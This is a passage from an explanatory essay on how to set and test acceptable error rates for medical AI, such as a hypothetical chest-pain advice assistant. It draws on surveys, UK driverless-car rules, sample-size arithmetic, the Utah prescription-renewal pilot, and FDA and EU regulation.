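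As Arvidsson pointed out to the University of Gothenburg, an AI that called every patient ill would miss no serious disease but would be useless. No other method can guarantee the public's limit of no missed cases.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what the AI is for. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Australian dermatologists and trainees in 2024 and received 122 replies, a response rate of 16.2%. Of these respondents, 52% wanted an AI that helps dermatologists with diagnosis to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, but only 38% wanted this of an AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. In an earlier survey, with data from 2019, the first figure was 63%. The drop may mean that dermatologists have become more used to AI, though the two surveys could easily have attracted different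 people.

### Whether these preferences show the right limit

Distrust probably explains part of the gap. According to the Gothenburg announcement, few Swedish respondents reported high trust in AI, and Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive colleagues whom they know and like. Distrust can be reasonable, but a lower limit is a poor remedy for it. If staff doubt that an AI's measured error rate of 6% will hold for their own patients, reducing the limit to 4% won't resolve that doubt, but testing the AI on those patients would.

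The Swedish survey also let respondents ask for fewer misses and fewer unnecessary referrals without giving anything up, such as a shorter wait or a lower cost. They might have asked just as much of a new nurse. A better survey would randomly assign some people to set a limit for a human replacement, and would tell everyone what happens to patients if the replacement is rejected.

Surveys that make people choose between whole packages of features come closer to a real decision, but their results conflict. Ploug and colleagues (2021) used this method with a representative sample of Danish adults. Respondents cared most about a physician having ultimate responsibility, followed by explainability and testing for discrimination. Accuracy, one of the six features compared, mattered less. In a later survey, accuracy mattered most, and having a clinician present made people 18.4% more likely to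 choose an AI-assisted visit (Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026)). The results of such surveys depend partly on the options, because accuracy will seem less important if every AI on offer is fairly accurate.

Preferences are better evidence of how much people mind each kind of error. The Swedish public and physicians accepted the same number of unnecessary referrals, but the public was less willing to accept a missed emergency. A committee could use that difference when deciding how heavily to weigh misses. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* observes that developers mostly set the performance targets now, often with no sign that they have considered what users want.

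### A human standard for driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already applies a human standard to machines. It requires safety principles that aim for driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with them than without them. In June 2026 the government published draft principles that hold the vehicles to the same standard as these drivers, not a higher one. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), it explains that it feared a higher standard would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits, and that industry respondents said nobody had defined such a standard.

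A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers have 50 injury crashes per 100 million miles and the others have 200. If the others drive a fifth of the miles, the average is 80. A driverless car with a rate of 60 would beat the average driver but fail the legal standard. Under the draft, any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The machine therefore gets no allowance for human weaknesses, which is part of what people want from a stricter limit. A hospital could do the same by comparing its AI with competent, well-rested clinicians.

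The draft sets no maximum crash rate. The government considered one but decided that early fleets would be too small to show whether they met it. If careful drivers had one serious crash every ten million miles, for example, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police data are unreliable. techUK, a technology trade association, argues that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until driverless vehicles are as common as conventional ones.

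The government instead intends to test behaviour. The draft's ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Officials who run driving tests and those who certify vehicles have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for machines. They will use it first for commercial pilot schemes and probably later for full authorization, with evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. The government must then monitor authorized vehicles and report each year on whether they meet the Act's two aims.

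A driving test works for people partly because someone who handles several junctions well can usually handle others. The government assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them, but a machine might pass the test and still fail oddly at a junction that looks easy. Monitoring is therefore essential, and a transport minister confirmed in a parliamentary debate on 25 November 2026 that it will continue once the vehicles are on the road (Salisbury 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). The industry group ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), supports the principles but wants clear definitions and objective metrics. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) says the government plans to put the final version of the principles before Parliament in 2027.

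A similar test for the chest-pain assistant could check whether it asks about sweating and tells people when to call an ambulance. Its developer could also measure error rates before release, using thousands of past patients with known diagnoses, so there is less reason to go without a numerical error limit in medicine than in road transport.

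## Setting a limit and testing an AI against it

Suppose a company wants to offer the chest-pain assistant to the public and expects it to reassure 600,000 people a year. It proposes to borrow the lower end of the emergency physicians' range, a miss rate of 1%. The company has to make several decisions before that number means anything, and it should make most of them before it sees any test results. (All the figures for this assistant are invented.)

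### Deciding what to test

The company should start by naming the task and the users. "Advice about chest pain" is too vague to test. A much better description is "telling adults at home, from a typed conversation alone, whether to go to hospital now". The borrowed limit may not suit that task, because it assumes a heart tracing and blood tests. In the study of people who phoned about chest pain, questions alone couldn't reliably identify those with acute coronary syndrome. If the same is true of its users, the company will have to narrow the task. For example, the assistant could reassure only young adults with no known risk factors and send everyone else for a heart tracing.

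The company also has to test the product that people will use, including its instructions, its safety filters and any documents it looks up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses such tests in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper it released for comment in August 2026. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the general-purpose model inside it, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved.)

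The company must also define a miss. If it borrows the physicians' limit, it should also borrow their definition, a major cardiac event within 30 days. Some cases will still be unclear. Suppose the assistant tells a woman that her pain is probably muscular but that she should call an ambulance if it spreads to her arm, and an hour later she calls one. The company could reasonably count that as a miss or not, but if it decides after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose whichever answer helps it pass. It could also set a separate, lower limit for misses that end in death, since they are the most severe.

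False alarms need a limit too, because an assistant could avoid missing any heart attacks by sending everyone to hospital. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper treats needless referrals as a harm. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, also wants regulators to consider both missed cases and false alarms.

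The company then needs a human benchmark. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options from the FDA's paper: a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". The two options could produce very different limits, because pooled opinions are considerably more accurate than one clinician's. For this assistant, the median nurse on a phone line is the fairer benchmark, because people who call about chest pain can't consult a panel.

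If a nurse will check the assistant's replies before users see them, the company should test the nurse and the assistant together, because their combined error rate can be higher or lower than the assistant's own.

### Setting the limits

If the assistant reassures 600,000 people a year with a miss rate of 1%, 6,000 of them would go on to have a cardiac event. A physician who reassures 500 people a year at the same rate would miss five, so the 1,200 such physicians needed to reassure 600,000 people would also miss 6,000 in total. Even so, the assistant's total sounds scandalous in a way that one physician's five misses do not.

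The total therefore doesn't show that the limit is wrong. It has to be compared with the number of misses there would have been among the same people without the assistant. If they would all have called a nurse with a miss rate of 0.5%, the nurse would have missed 3,000 of them, so the assistant causes 3,000 additional misses. If they would have guessed, and 2% of those who stayed at home had turned out to be ill, there would have been 12,000 misses, so the assistant prevents 6,000. The company has to find out which of these is closer to the truth, perhaps by asking people, before the assistant answers them, what they would do without it.

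The company should also set a minimum sensitivity, because an assistant could meet the limit on its miss rate and still miss about one heart attack in seven. If 50 of every 1,000 users are having a heart attack, and the assistant reassures seven of them along with 760 healthy people, its miss rate (the share of reassured users who are having a heart attack) would be only 0.9%.

An assistant can have a low average error rate and still fail one group much more often. Suppose a tenth of the people it reassures have diabetes, which can make heart attack symptoms less typical, and it handles their cases badly.

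| | People reassured | Miss rate | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 60,000 | 8% | 4,800 |
| Everyone else | 540,000 | 0.2% | 1,080 |
| Total | 600,000 | 0.98% | 5,880 |

The assistant meets the 1% limit overall, but it is dangerous for a group that makes up a tenth of its users and accounts for four-fifths of the missed cases. Applying the same limit to each important group separately would expose the problem. The company should choose the groups in advance on medical grounds, and include people who describe their symptoms differently, such as those writing in a second language. If it checks hundreds of groups after the test, some will appear to fail by chance.

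### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the company follows up 300 people whom the assistant reassured and finds no misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, after *n* cases with no misses, the upper limit of the miss rate is about

3 ÷ *n*.

The company would therefore need 3,000 clean cases to support a claim of "under 0.1%". The same arithmetic applies to each group, so 300 clean cases spread over ten groups provide very little evidence about any one group.

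A test that allows no misses will also often fail a good product. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of completing 300 cases without a miss. The company can improve its chances by testing the assistant on more cases and allowing a few misses.

| Misses allowed | Cases needed to show a rate under 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% |
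| 1 | 475 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 87% |
| 3 | 775 | 93% |

The company must choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it starts with 300 cases, finds a miss and then keeps adding cases until it passes, it has given itself several chances to pass, and the result no longer carries 95% confidence.

These numbers count only the people the assistant reassured, and someone has to follow each of them for 30 days. If the assistant reassures 77% of its users, reaching 300 reassured people takes about 390 consultations.

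The FDA worries that a generative AI product can receive so many different inputs that testing a representative sample may be impractical, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. This variety does make rare faults hard to find. But the formula above doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. It does require a random sample of what real users type, which the company doesn't have before release. Cases written for testing are a poor substitute because real users leave out important facts.

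Similar test cases count for less than different ones. Suppose the company takes 300 past patients and writes ten versions of each, changing the wording or the patient's age. If the assistant's results on two versions of the same case have a correlation of *r*, and there are *m* versions of each, then *n* test cases are worth roughly

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases are worth about 545, so a clean result supports "under 0.55%" and not "under 0.1%". By the same formula, the 1,100 tasks in NOHARM, which are versions of 100 consultations, are worth somewhere between 115 and 185 independent cases. The variants are still useful for finding out whether irrelevant details change the advice.

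### Comparing the assistant with a nurse

The company might also want to show that its assistant is no worse than a nurse. It can't prove the two are exactly equal, so it uses a non-inferiority test to check whether the assistant is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

The company could randomly assign callers to a nurse or to the assistant. Suppose both have a true miss rate of 0.5% and the margin is 0.25 percentage points. For an 80% chance of passing, the trial would need to follow about 9,800 reassured people in each group. With a margin of 0.5 points, it would need only about 2,500. The smaller trial would cost less, but the wider margin would allow the assistant to miss up to twice as many cases as the nurse. At this scale, that means up to 3,000 more people a year. Whoever chooses the margin should justify it by what patients would gain in return, such as a faster answer,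 not by the cost of the trial.

A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small trial will usually fail to find a difference whether or not one exists. If a nurse missed one of 200 people and the assistant missed three of 200, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the assistant's true miss rate could easily be almost 4%.

### Releasing the assistant in stages

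After a full launch, the AI would reassure about 50,000 people before the company had complete 30-day follow-up results for anyone. If the true miss rate were 3%, it would have missed about 1,500 cases by then.

A safer test begins with what the FDA's paper calls shadow deployment. The assistant would produce advice for real callers, but a nurse who couldn't see that advice would handle the call. Next, the assistant could answer while a nurse approved each reply before the caller saw it. Only then would the company let it answer alone, at first for 3,000 people. At full scale, the assistant would serve that many people in less than two days, so the main drawback is the wait for results.

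Utah is trying something similar with prescriptions. In January 2026 the state began a 12-month pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*).

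Healthesystems describes three phases. In the first, which covers 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000, licensed professionals review every decision afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

With 250 patients and 192 drugs, reviewers would see little more than one patient per drug on average, so most drugs would hardly be tested. With 250 prescriptions in each class, finding no errors would show that the class's error rate was below about 1.2%. Both accounts describe the threshold as a number of reviewed cases and give no maximum error rate. Reaching that number is a poor reason on its own to move to the next stage, because an AI that performed badly would reach it just as quickly.

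In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). It passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. So for every 1,000 requests, physicians disagreed with about 65 of the AI's renewal recommendations. Some of those disagreements may have been harmless or debatable. Before the launch, Doctronic had said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News (2026)). Matching treatment plans is different from agreeing on renewals, which is a good reason not to use the 99% figure to predict the 91%.

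Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board asked that the program be suspended, and the state replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The early results are a good argument for having the first phase and for not ending it yet, since the disagreements were found before those renewals reached a pharmacy.

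### Monitoring and withdrawal

Each month after release, the company could telephone a random 1,000 of the people its assistant reassured, or only 2% of them. If the true miss rate is 0.2%, it should find about two misses. It could investigate whenever it finds six or more, which would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of months, or about once in five years. If the miss rate rose to 1%, the company would have a 93% chance of finding at least six misses in a single month's sample.

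The company should write down what happens next before it launches. A reasonable set of rules would be:

- With six misses in a month, a nurse checks every reassurance until the company has found the cause.
- With ten, the assistant stops reassuring anyone and sends everyone with chest pain to a nurse or an emergency service.
- The same happens after a single death if the cause could affect many people, such as a misread unit of measurement.
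- If the company can't establish what happened to at least 95% of the people it sampled, it treats the month as a failure.

Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the number of users should have the authority to apply the error limits. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on when a change in performance should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. For an assistant that people use at home, the developer is probably the only one who could do the monitoring.

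An update to the model requires a new test, because the old test measured a different version. Smaller changes can matter too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to prompts, safeguards and how a product looks up information. If the company rents its model from another developer, the model may change without notice. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to detect this. That would be cheap and sensible, but it can't replace testing on new cases, because developers gradually fit their products to any test they see repeatedly.

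The company should also keep comparing new versions with the nurse. If it compares each version only with the previous one, every version can be slightly worse and still pass. Ten increases of 0.05 percentage points would double the miss rate from 0.5% to 1%.

### How a test can mislead

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A convenient benchmark | The human error rate comes from other patients, or from clinicians who lacked their usual information |
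| Missing follow-up | The results cover fewer people than the AI advised |
| An excluded subgroup | The list of exclusions includes people who will use the product |
| A limit fixed after the results | No dated plan states the limit, or the published definition of a miss differs from the planned one |
| Repeated test cases | The AI does much better on old or public cases than on new ones |

Incomplete follow-up is especially dangerous because the people who don't answer the phone may be in hospital or dead. Suppose the company samples 1,000 people, reaches 700 and finds two misses. It could report a miss rate of 0.3%. But if eight of the other 300 had a heart attack, the true rate would be 1%. Hospital records and death registers can supply much of the missing data.

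Excluding a group from the test can have just as large an effect. If the company had left out people with diabetes, it would have measured a miss rate of 0.2%, about a fifth of the rate among its users. A company may have good reasons to exclude a group, but its product should then refuse to reassure people in that group.

A limit chosen after the test is harder to detect, because the company can usually cite a respectable source for it. If the test finds a miss rate of 1.4%, the company can say that emergency physicians accept up to 2%. It could also stop counting people whose heart attack happened on the day of the conversation. Either choice might be defensible if the company had made it before the test. Outsiders can check when it was made only if the company filed its plan beforehand with a regulator or a public registry.

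### What regulators require

At the end of 2026, none of the main rules or proposals for general AI advice states how often the advice may be wrong.

The FDA's discussion paper comes closest to describing a full procedure. It ranks a product's risk by how independently the product acts and how bad the consequences of an error would be. Innolitics reports that advice on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain ranks as high risk, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Developers would test a product's knowledge, safety behaviour and performance in different groups against criteria fixed in advance. They would then confirm the results with real patient data, actors playing patients, shadow deployment or a clinical trial, depending on the risk.

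The paper leaves open how large these tests should be, and *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that it doesn't describe how much scrutiny each level of risk would require. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or several years. That policy would cover only software that counts as a medical device, which, as Bettelheim points out, leaves out some of the AI in healthcare.

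There were more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce objects to testing an AI for general "competency", as medical boards test doctors, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It has a commercial interest in how the FDA regulates, but it is right about this, because an AI that passes a broad exam may still fail on an easy case. The Chamber also doesn't want the FDA to presume that products for patients are riskier than products for clinicians. It says the risk depends on whether anyone checks the advice before someone acts on it. By that reasoning, the chest-pain assistant would still rank as high-risk.

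The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring catches them after they have affected patients. The exchange makes sense for software that drafts a letter for a doctor to read, but much less sense for an assistant that could reassure 50,000 people before the first full results arrive, unless the company has to release it in small stages.

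European rules leave manufacturers to set the limit on errors. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against benefits. Manufacturers must specify in their clinical evaluation plan how they will judge this, which makes it harder to invent a limit later. They must also report a statistically significant rise in certain incidents, using a method set out beforehand. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and developers to declare that level, but these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Britain's device regulations require a similar weighing of risks and benefits, and since June 2025 they have set stricter duties to monitor products on the market.

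Regulators can set an acceptable error rate when the task is narrow enough. Under FDA rules, a rapid flu test compared with a molecular test must detect at least 80% of the infections the molecular test finds, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 70%. It must also give a negative result for at least 95% of people in whom the molecular test finds no infection. Manufacturers must retest their products every year against current strains.

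| Rules or proposal | Does it state an error rate? |
|---|---|
| FDA rules for rapid flu tests | Yes, for both missed infections and false alarms |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No, the manufacturer justifies its own |
| EU AI Act | No, the developer declares the accuracy |
| British device regulations | No |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Not in published accounts, which give numbers of cases to review |

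A regulator could write a similar rule for the chest-pain assistant, because doctors largely agree on what a heart attack is and hospital records show who had one. Writing a rule for a chatbot that answers any medical question would be much harder. A single limit for all its answers would let thousands of good replies about colds make up for bad ones about chest pain, so the regulator would need a separate limit and test for each dangerous condition.
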